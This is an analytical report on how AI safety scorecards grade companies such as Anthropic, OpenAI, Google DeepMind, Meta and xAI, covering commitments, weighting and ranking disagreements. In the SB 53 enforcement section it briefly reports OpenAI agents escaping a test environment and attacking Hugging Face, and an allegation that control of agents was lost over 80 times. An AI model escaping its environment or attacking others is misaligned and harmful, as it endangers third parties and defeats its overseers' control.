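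Reviewers set their own weights, so the effect of either indicator is uncertain. If a reviewer weights the domain's ten indicators equally and grades one of them A for compliance and F for noncompliance, that indicator can move the domain score by 0.4 and the overall score by 0.07. xAI led Meta by 0.08 in December 2025, and xAI had answered the survey while Meta hadn't. The survey indicator could account for most of that lead even if the two companies handled risk equally well.

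There is a decent case for the survey indicator, since answering is a form of disclosure and the answers contain information that companies publish nowhere else. The answers can also lower a company's score. Google DeepMind disclosed that it pays its external evaluators, and reviewers held this against the independence of its testing. The indicator's weakness is double counting, because a company that answers gets credit for taking part and again, in other domains, for what it reports.

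The superintelligence indicator is harder to defend as a measure of information sharing, because it measures agreement with a policy that the institute campaigns for. A company could publish every test result and every incident, say openly that it intends to build superintelligence, and still lose credit for refusing to sign the superintelligence statement. In December 2025, reviewers noted approvingly that Z.ai's leadership had endorsed the statement. The domain also has an indicator for engagement with AI safety regulation, under which reviewers marked OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta down for opposing particular bills. Readers who think those bills were bad law would want to give that indicator less weight.

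### Replies from companies and limits the institute admits

The companies reply mainly through the survey. Three of seven answered in July 2025, five of eight in December and five of nine in July 2026. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not answer the first time but have since.

Some companies have also done what the index recommended. In July 2025 the institute urged companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, which only OpenAI had done. Anthropic has since published its own, and Google DeepMind has described its policy in the survey. In December 2025 the institute asked Meta to complete the survey, and Meta did. Z.ai has still not published the framework it promised in Seoul, though the institute asked it to. These steps don't prove that the grades influenced the companies, and most of them took little effort. The institute itself says companies can follow its recommendations "with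 relatively modest effort".

The institute is fairly open about the weaknesses of its method. Like AI Lab Watch, it relies mostly on public information and often cannot tell whether a company has done nothing or just has not disclosed what it did. It has to take official reports as true. It does not grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. It treats benchmark results as a floor, since they miss harms such as users' suicides or the effects of AI on schools. In July 2025 it admitted that its approach was rather Western and emphasized self-governance and disclosure, which are less common in Chinese companies. Later editions give reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation to correct for this.

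The Future of Life Institute acknowledges "an inherent tension" between letting the panel's experts choose their own weights and keeping the grades consistent. It could ease that tension, without naming anyone, by publishing the number of reviewers in each domain and the highest and lowest grade each company received. Readers could then see whether a company's C came from agreement or from a B and a D.

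## Scoring whether companies keep their commitments

The Future of Life Institute's panel grades companies' conduct together with their plans, research and openness. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores only whether companies do what they promised. It covers all 16 companies that signed the White House's eight voluntary commitments, 15 of them in 2023 and Apple in July 2024. These commitments are older than most safety frameworks.

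OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta tied at 67%. The average was 53%. xAI did not sign the commitments, so the study doesn't cover it.

### Thirty yes-or-no questions

The eight commitments cover testing models by attacking them, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-generated content, reporting on models publicly, researching societal risks, and using AI on problems such as climate change. Wang and colleagues split them into 30 indicators, each a direct excerpt from the commitments. A company got 1 point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. The study excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

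A zero can therefore mean that a company broke its commitment or that it kept the commitment without disclosing this. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues accept that a company might have good security reasons for not describing how it protects its model weights.

Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 76% of the marks before the whole group settled the rest. They initially disagreed on about seven of the 30 indicators per company. OpenAI met 25 indicators, Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Microsoft 22, so one changed mark could tie any two neighbouring companies in the top four.

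Some points were too easy to get. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. Anthropic seems to be one of the companies without such models, since its Claude models produced text. If its four labelling indicators are left out, Anthropic has 20 of 26 points, or 76.9%, by this report's calculation, compared with 76.7% for Google.

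The researchers also gave companies credit for good steps even when the companies' other actions worked against those steps. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues scored this way for consistency, but they question whether such vague promises mean much.

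### Two ways to average the same marks

The headline percentages count every indicator equally, so public reporting, which has seven indicators, makes up 23% of the total. Rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws has two indicators and makes up 7%. The study also gives each company's average across the eight commitments, weighted at 12.5% each. The last column below is this report's own calculation, using only the 12 indicators on product safety and system security, which are closest to what a safety framework covers.

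| Company | 30 indicators equal | 8 commitments equal | Safety and security only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 85% | 92% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 77% | 92% |
| Google | 77% | 72% | 58% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 74% | 67% |
| Amazon | 67% | 61% | 50% |
| Meta | 67% | 63% | 50% |

Microsoft passes Google when the eight commitments count equally, and its lead is larger when only safety and security count. Microsoft got full marks for rewarding reports of flaws, while Google got half, and two of the three points for protecting model weights, while Google got one. Google leads in the first column because of its scores on public reporting, societal research and similar commitments. Meta passes Amazon in the second column and ties with it in the other two.

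OpenAI and Anthropic stay on top in all three columns. They were the only companies to earn the point for sharing information with the government, because both had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. They were also the only ones whose testing covered every risk area the White House had listed.

The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% for protecting model weights and its table gives 23%, but this inconsistency doesn't affect these companies. The difference matches three points for Palantir that the table includes and the text does not.

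### The Seoul tracker

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments, including all seven compared here. Signatories had until 10 February 2025 to publish a framework. Nine days later, the Midas Project announced that ten of the sixteen, including Meta and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. The announcement doesn't give the other companies' grades, so it can't be used to rank them.

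Meta was among the ten even though it had published its framework in the month it was due, so the Midas Project must have found something missing in the text. It also called the risk thresholds of all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, vague and incomplete. A low grade in the tracker could therefore mean that a company didn't deliver a framework or that the one it delivered was poor.

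### Promises kept and promises broken

xAI has the clearest record of failures among the four companies. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, as Stelling and colleagues point out. It also missed the Seoul deadline with only a draft framework, and exceeded the finished version's limit on dishonest answers a week after publishing it. It has since revised the framework twice, so it has at least kept the document current.

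The other three companies met the Seoul deadline, or came close to it, with complete frameworks. That is a real case of follow-through, on one of the few promises with a date attached. Whether they have followed those frameworks since is much harder to tell. The White House study shows what they could document by the end of 2024:

- Microsoft described a secure environment for its model weights and paid outsiders for reporting flaws in its AI systems. It earned no point for external red-teaming or for publishing safety evaluations.
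- Amazon published safety evaluations and accepted reports of flaws in its AI systems. Like Microsoft, it got no credit for external red-teaming.
- Meta documented both internal and external red-teaming and published safety evaluations. It got none of the three points for protecting weights.

Meta's zero on the model-weights commitment is less damaging than it looks, because the commitment covers only proprietary and unreleased models and Meta published its main ones. But Meta overstated its compliance with the information-sharing commitment. It claimed to have met it by publishing material about its models, which Wang and colleagues did not count as sharing. Meta still earned three of the four points for that commitment on other evidence.

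Anthropic's record is unusually easy to check because the company keeps a public page listing its commitments and what it has done about each. Wang and colleagues recommend that other companies do the same. Of the six companies in the table, only Anthropic had a documented programme for detecting insider threats.

OpenAI, which has the highest score in the study, faces most of the accusations from 2026. In February it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in its Preparedness Framework. The framework required special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI denied breaking its framework, whose wording it called "ambiguous", and said the safeguards were needed only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to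 work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI had published this reading in the safety report released with the model. It judged that the model lacked such autonomy, but said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous at all.

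In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI again, this time of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This accusation should be easier to settle than the earlier one, because it depends on whether the assessments are public.

### Enforcement under SB 53

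Both accusations rely on California's SB 53, which sets fines of up to $1 million per violation and forbids misleading statements about compliance. Most of the law's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine for one violation would be less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. Fines for several violations could add up to more, and the reputational damage might matter more than the money.

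California does not seem to have announced any fines under the law. When Nolan asked about GPT-5.3-Codex, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It was the largest incident of the year, but California said it did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A month after the attack, OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

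California sued OpenAI over the attack in November. The caption of the attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. SB 53 may still play a part, because an unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

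No court has yet ruled on these allegations. One is the attorney general's claim that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If a state with legal powers can't get a full account of a company's conduct, a scorer who reads public documents is unlikely to get one.

California's AI rules may change. The state's attorney general and a state senator have introduced a bill to slow AI development and manage its risks better, as CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* reports. California also still has to decide how to put SB 53 into practice, including how detailed frameworks must be, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026).

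### Why a weak promise is easy to keep

A scorer could calculate the share of a company's promises that it kept, counting only those that outsiders can check. A company that broke three of its twenty precise promises would score 85%, while a company that made only two easy promises and kept both would score 100%, even if it did less for safety. This method can therefore give a company a higher score for promising less.

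xAI's limit on dishonesty shows how this works in practice. Anyone could see that xAI had exceeded the limit, because the framework named a test and a number. Meta's "acceptable levels" promise has neither. If a scorer had only these two promises to go on, xAI would look worse than Meta on adherence because it had been more specific.

A company can also improve its score by deleting a promise it expects to break. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Safety Index panel called the leading labs' and Meta's weakened pledges to pause "moving the goalposts". A score that measures only adherence would not register the change, because a company cannot break a pledge that no longer exists. SB 53 has a similar gap. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, describes the law as asking a company to adopt a plan of its choice, be honest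 about it and change it "as needed".

The White House commitments had an even bigger loophole. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier of the time, which included GPT-4. Read literally, it placed no obligations on a company whose models never passed that frontier. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model regardless, which makes the scores more useful but means they measure something slightly different from what the companies signed.

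Companies are also hard to compare because some receive more scrutiny than others. The White House study leaves out xAI, the AI Safety Index leaves out Microsoft and Amazon, and AI Lab Watch leaves out Amazon. Watchdogs, journalists and now the state of California scrutinize OpenAI. Amazon may have few known failures because it behaves well or because hardly anyone has checked.

### Discounting SaferAI's totals

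One way around the problem is to start from the strength of the written framework and then take credit away for promises the company doesn't keep. The calculations below are this report's own and use SaferAI's totals, recomputed from its four dimension scores to avoid some of the rounding. If $S$ is a company's total and $d$ is the share of its credit that it loses, its adjusted total is $S(1-d)$. It falls level with a rival whose total is $R$ when

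$$d = 1 - \frac{R}{S}.$$

The table shows how far each company's score could fall before it matches the score of Meta, Microsoft or xAI, if that rival's score doesn't fall.

| Company | Total | To Meta's level | To Microsoft's level | To xAI's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34.25% | 38% | 47% | 53% |
| OpenAI | 33.25% | 36% | 45% | 52% |
| Meta | 21.25% | – | 14% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 20.5% | Already below | 11% | 22% |
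| Microsoft | 18.25% | Already below | – | 12% |
| Amazon | 17.75% | Already below | Already below | 10% |

Anthropic and OpenAI would each have to lose more than a third of their credit to fall level with Meta, if Meta kept all of its own. If Meta lost a fifth of its credit, Anthropic would have to lose about half. Google DeepMind's lead over Microsoft is much less secure, since losing one ninth of its credit would put the two level.

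A uniform discount is crude because breaking a promise to pause is worse than running a test late, but removing credit only where a company breaks a commitment gives similar results. Without credit for its policy on halting, OpenAI would lose 1.6 points and still be more than 10 points ahead of Meta. Without any credit for governance, Anthropic would score 22%, still just above Meta, and Google DeepMind would score 17.5%, below both Microsoft and Amazon.

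As a rough illustration, the White House scores can stand in for real adherence data, although they concern different promises and predate most of the frameworks SaferAI scored. Multiplying each company's SaferAI total by its White House percentage gives OpenAI 27.7, Anthropic 27.4, Google 15.7, Meta 14.2, Microsoft 13.4 and Amazon 11.8. OpenAI moves ahead of Anthropic, and Google moves ahead of Meta, but the top two remain far ahead of the rest.

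xAI has no White House score to multiply by. If it kept its full 16 points for that reason, it would rank third, ahead of Google, with the most clearly documented failures of the four companies. An adherence scorecard would have to give xAI some figure, and its record so far suggests a low one.

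## Why the scorecards rank the same companies differently

Five scorecards publish results for most of the seven companies. The table converts each result into a rank among those seven, and companies with equal published scores share a rank. The dates show when the scorers stopped collecting evidence. A dash marks a company that the scorecard leaves out.

| Company | Leverhulme review, October 2023 | White House study, December 2024 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | SaferAI, October 2025 | AI Safety Index, June 2026 |
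|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 2= | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Meta | 6 | 5= | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Microsoft | 2= | 4 | 5= | 5= | – |
| Amazon | 5 | 5= | – | 5= | – |
| xAI | – | – | 5= | 7 | 5 |

Only SaferAI covers all seven companies. Its column uses the scores that Stelling and colleagues published in March 2026. The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings again in July, so the column may be out of date.

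### Counting the disagreements

The three most recent scorecards all rate Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These five companies form ten pairs, so two scorecards can be compared by counting the pairs in which both put the same company ahead. The counts are this report's own.

| Scorecards compared | Pairs they disagree on | Which pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI and AI Lab Watch | 2 of 10 | Google DeepMind and OpenAI; Google DeepMind and Meta |
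| SaferAI and the index | 1 of 10 | Google DeepMind and Meta |
| AI Lab Watch and the index | 1 of 10 | Google DeepMind and OpenAI |

All three scorecards give the same order for eight of the ten pairs of companies. The other two pairs both include Google DeepMind, which comes second on AI Lab Watch, third on the index and fourth on SaferAI's scorecard. Two random orderings of five companies would disagree on five pairs on average, so the scorecards agree far more than they would by chance.

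The scorecards share material, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems. The Future of Life Institute bases its safety frameworks domain on SaferAI's criteria and evidence, and it uses AI Lab Watch's list of published safety research in its existential safety domain.

A count of pairs also ignores how close the companies' scores are, and two companies can be nearly tied on one scorecard but clearly separated on the other. SaferAI puts Meta ahead of Google DeepMind by less than one point out of 100, while AI Lab Watch puts Google DeepMind ahead by 16. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are less than 4 points apart on AI Lab Watch and about 13 apart on SaferAI's scorecard.

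### Four causes, and the case of Meta and Google DeepMind

The rankings can differ because scorers count different things, judge and weight them differently, and collect their evidence at different times. All four differences affect the rankings of Meta and Google DeepMind.

SaferAI scores only the text of a company's safety framework, while AI Lab Watch mostly scores what the company does. By this report's calculation, about 70% of Google DeepMind's lead on AI Lab Watch comes from two categories, risk assessment and safety research. SaferAI gives no credit for tests a company has run or papers it has published.

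Stelling and colleagues noticed the disagreement and explain that Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments to risk modelling and describes monitoring after release in more detail, while Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording. They say that the other scorecards include broader indicators, such as research output and model cards, so the assessments "complement rather than contradict each other".

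SaferAI's first edition gives them some support. It scored everything a company had published and rated Google DeepMind above Meta, but SaferAI has since rewritten its criteria.

The scorecards also differ in how they judge the frameworks. Scope alone can't explain the rankings, because in December 2025 the index's panel graded the same two frameworks under SaferAI's headings and still put Google DeepMind 0.83 points ahead of Meta, on a scale that runs to 4.3.

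On SaferAI's marks, Google DeepMind beats Meta under only one of the four headings, risk treatment, and by 7 points out of 100. The panel gave Google DeepMind a lead equivalent to about 19 points out of 100, by this report's calculation. Changing the weights on SaferAI's headings couldn't produce a lead that large. The two scales don't match exactly, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the panel judged Google DeepMind's text more favorably than SaferAI did.

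The scorers also used different criteria under the same headings. Stelling and colleagues check whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is well designed. They point out that a company could score well for defining a capability threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model. The index's reviewers reported how confident they were that the framework would prevent a catastrophe. A long list of threat scenarios helps a company under Stelling and colleagues' criteria but may not help much on the index.

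Weights can still determine which of two companies with similar scores ranks higher. Google DeepMind would tie with Meta on SaferAI's scorecard if the weight on risk treatment rose from 25% to about 32%, with the other three dimensions sharing the rest equally. No plausible reweighting of AI Lab Watch would bring Meta level with Google DeepMind, because Google DeepMind scores higher in every category.

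Weighting can be hard to tell from scope, because leaving something out is the same as giving it a weight of zero. SaferAI, for example, gives published research no credit. The distinction is clearest for things that two scorecards both count, such as risk coverage. The index's panel praised Google DeepMind's coverage, and Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four risk domains they looked for, but coverage makes up only 5% of their total score.

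The scorecards use evidence from different dates. AI Lab Watch's last update and the index's cut-off date are eleven months apart, and in that time Google DeepMind and Meta each replaced their framework once. Google DeepMind's lead over Meta on the index fell from 0.98 in December 2025 to 0.69 in July 2026, although the panel also changed.

Timing matters more for Meta and xAI. The December 2025 edition of the index put xAI narrowly ahead of Meta. If the comparison used that edition, the index would disagree with each of SaferAI and AI Lab Watch on two pairs of companies instead of one, and the disagreements would no longer all involve Google DeepMind. The index differs from its previous edition on one pair, the same number as it differs from SaferAI.

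### What Microsoft and Amazon gain and lose

Microsoft and Amazon appear in fewer of the recent scorecards, which makes their positions look more settled than they are. Six of the 21 possible pairs among the seven companies involve Amazon, and only SaferAI has scored Amazon recently, so the recent scorecards can't show any disagreement about those pairs.

Microsoft's two recent scores differ widely. SaferAI gives it 18%, close to Google DeepMind's 20%, while AI Lab Watch gives it 3%, about a seventh of Google DeepMind's score. SaferAI also gives Amazon 18%. An assessment of Amazon's conduct might bring a similar drop, but it might not, since Amazon's security is strong and AI Lab Watch gives weight to security.

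Microsoft and Amazon also avoid bad publicity. They got neither the pages of criticism nor the list of recommendations that came with xAI's F in July 2026. But they lose the chance to improve in public, as Meta did on the index. None of the scores in the table reflects Microsoft's 2026 framework.

Readers who combine the scorecards have to decide how to handle missing scores. They could leave Amazon out, which is honest but doesn't help anyone choosing a supplier. They could give it zero wherever it has no score, which treats missing information as bad performance. They could guess its scores from those of similar companies, but the most similar one, Microsoft, got very different scores from the two scorecards that rated it. The scores aren't missing at random, because the index picks companies for the strength of their models, and a company with weaker models may also have run fewer tests.

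### Lessons from sustainability ratings

Investors have faced this problem for longer with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance, on which agencies often disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 firms. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Credit ratings from different agencies correlate at about 0.99.

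Berg and colleagues split the disagreement into three parts. Scope differences arise when one agency counts something, such as lobbying, and another doesn't. Measurement differences arise when two agencies assess the same thing with different indicators; one might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases. Weight differences arise when agencies give the same thing more or less importance. On average, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%.

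They reached these figures in three steps:

1. They sorted all 709 of the agencies' indicators into 64 categories, and averaged each agency's indicators within a category to get a category score for each firm.
2. They used regression to estimate how much weight each agency gave to each category. The estimated weights reproduced the agencies' real ratings well, explaining between 79% and 99% of the variation.
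3. They compared the ratings in pairs. Categories that only one agency covered gave the scope part. Applying identical weights to the shared categories left the measurement part, and whatever remained was weight.

Weight's share stayed small when Berg and colleagues used an alternative, regression-based split, but scope then mattered as much as measurement, so the order of those two is less certain. Agencies disagreed even about facts that anyone can look up. Their scores for whether a firm separates the roles of chair and chief executive correlated at only 0.59.

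The first step would work for AI safety scorecards. Someone could sort SaferAI's 65 criteria, AI Lab Watch's criteria and the index's 37 indicators into common categories, such as security, outside testing and the policy on halting. The second step, estimating the weights, would be unnecessary for SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, which publish theirs. The index's reviewers choose their own weights and grade in confidence, and regression couldn't recover those weights because many different sets would fit five companies' scores perfectly.

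The percentages describe the average disagreement across hundreds of firms, so they don't apply to a set of five companies, where a single changed mark could move the shares a lot. But the same kind of breakdown can be done for a single firm. Berg and colleagues do this for Barrick Gold, tracing the gap between two agencies' ratings of the company to particular categories. The comparison of Meta and Google DeepMind above is a rough version of the same exercise.

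Their finding about weights fits the scorecards fairly well, with one exception. Giving all seven of AI Lab Watch's categories equal weight leaves both of its disagreements with SaferAI in place, but a modest change to SaferAI's weights removes the one about Meta. Weights matter a great deal only when companies are nearly tied.

Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", or halo effect. A firm that scored well with an agency in one category tended to score well with it in the others, even after controlling for the firm and the category. The effect explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. One possible reason is that agencies assign analysts to firms instead of topics, so an analyst's good overall impression of a firm affects every score.

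Among the five companies, none has a lower letter grade in any domain of the July 2026 index than a company ranked below it, a pattern that a halo effect could produce. Letter grades hide small reversals, though, such as OpenAI scoring higher than Anthropic on risk assessment when both got a C+. SaferAI's dimension scores are much less consistent. For example, xAI scores 15 points higher than Microsoft on risk identification but 23 points lower on risk treatment. The index's pattern could equally mean that companies that take safety seriously do so in every domain, and five companies are too few to tell which explanation is right.

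SaferAI's scores have some protection against the halo effect because two researchers split the first round of scoring by dimension, so neither had to judge a company as a whole.

### Tests that the scorecards could publish

Statisticians call a total built from many separate measures a composite indicator. The standard guide to building one is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Its examples are rankings of countries, but most of its advice also applies to ranking companies.

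The handbook calls weights "essentially value judgements", whichever method produces them, and adds that equal weighting is still a choice of weights. It warns about double counting, as when two indicators measure nearly the same thing and together get twice the weight. It also recommends testing a ranking by leaving out one indicator at a time and by changing how marks are converted to a common scale, how gaps in the data are filled, how indicators are weighted and how scores are combined. It then recommends publishing the scores and ranks with a margin of uncertainty and reporting which choices affected them most.

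| What the handbook recommends publishing | AI Lab Watch | SaferAI | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Between domains only |
| Scores for the components | Yes | Yes, with reasons for all 780 marks | Letter grades for each domain |
| Ranks with one component left out | No | No | No |
| Ranks under other weights | No | No | No |
| Ranks under another way of combining scores | No | No | No |
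| Margin of uncertainty | No | No | No |

The scorecards do well on openness and badly on testing. SaferAI also follows the handbook's advice to compare a composite score with other ratings when it discusses Meta and Google DeepMind. Among the older scorecards, the White House study comes closest to publishing a test, because it averages the same marks in two ways.

The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which ranks countries, runs similar tests on its own ranking. It leaves out each indicator in turn, and removing the one for low-carbon energy has the largest effect, shifting countries by a combined 34 places. It also tries equal weights in place of its own (0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 for its three pillars) and a different kind of average. It concludes that these choices matter for a few countries, particularly those in the middle of the ranking. Google DeepMind's movement between second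 and fourth fits that pattern, although few companies can be in the middle of a ranking of five.

All three scorecards use a weighted sum or a plain average, so a high score in one area can fully make up for a low score in another. A geometric average multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so a very low score lowers the total much more. The handbook suggests it for builders who want to limit this compensation.

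This report recalculated SaferAI's totals as geometric averages of the four dimension scores. OpenAI passes Anthropic, by 33.0 to 32.4, because its scores are more even. Leaving out governance also puts OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. Amazon passes Microsoft, whose 7% for risk identification now lowers its total more. Meta stays ahead of Google DeepMind, by 20.8 to 19.7, and xAI stays last.

The same calculation gives harsher results on AI Lab Watch's category marks. Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind shrinks from more than 6 points to less than 1, which is within the rounding error of the marks. Every other company gets zero because each scores 0% in at least one category, so OpenAI would tie with DeepSeek. That is absurd as a measure of which company is doing more, but perhaps not to a reader who thinks that a company with no preparation for extreme security has failed, whatever else it does.

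### One total, a profile or a range

The handbook describes an old argument between "aggregators", who think a single number captures something real and attracts attention from the media and policymakers, and "non-aggregators", who would stop at a good set of separate indicators. The non-aggregators mainly object that the weights are arbitrary. The handbook supports neither position, and says a composite can be valid without an objective way of setting weights as long as the whole process is transparent.

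The best reason for a single total is that people use it. A minister or an investor won't read 780 marks. Stelling and colleagues argue that public scores can push companies to improve, and that numbers let outsiders track progress over time. A scorer who publishes a total also has to commit to whether Meta or Google DeepMind is doing better. If the scorer publishes only separate grades, readers will add them up anyway, probably with equal weights.

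However, a total can hide a serious failing. SaferAI's totals put xAI only two points behind Microsoft, even though xAI scored 5% for risk treatment. A profile, which lists the separate scores side by side as Alaga and colleagues proposed for their rubric, shows such failings but often produces no ranking. By this report's count, SaferAI's four dimension scores determine the order of only five of the ten pairs of companies regardless of weights, and AI Lab Watch's seven category marks determine six. In the remaining pairs, each company is ahead on at least one score, so the order depends on the weights.

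Giving each company a range of ranks keeps the ranking and shows its uncertainty. Among the five companies that all three recent scorecards cover, Anthropic always ranks first and xAI always ranks fifth. OpenAI ranks second or third, Meta third or fourth, and Google DeepMind second to fourth. These ranges aren't confidence intervals, because three scorecards are not a sample of all reasonable rubrics. Including the December 2025 index would extend Meta's range down to fifth and xAI's up to fourth. A range for a single scorecard would be more useful, because it would show how far each company's rank moves when that scorer's debatable choices change.

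A scorecard doesn't have to pick one of the three. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a proposed benchmark for the governance of AI agents that control robots, recommends reporting each dimension's score beside the total, ranking the systems under at least three sets of weights, and flagging any pair that swaps places. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch could do this with the marks they already publish. In SaferAI's case, readers would learn more from a flag beside Meta and Google DeepMind than from the one point that separates them.

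Merging the scorecards into one would be a worse solution. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because a single standard would fix an imperfect measure in place, invite firms to manipulate it and discourage research into better ones. They also find useful information in ratings that disagree. The risk of manipulation seems at least as great for safety frameworks, which a company can rewrite in a few weeks to suit a known list of criteria. Doing so would raise the company's SaferAI score a lot and its AI Lab Watch score very little, and readers would notice the gap only if both scorecards still existed.
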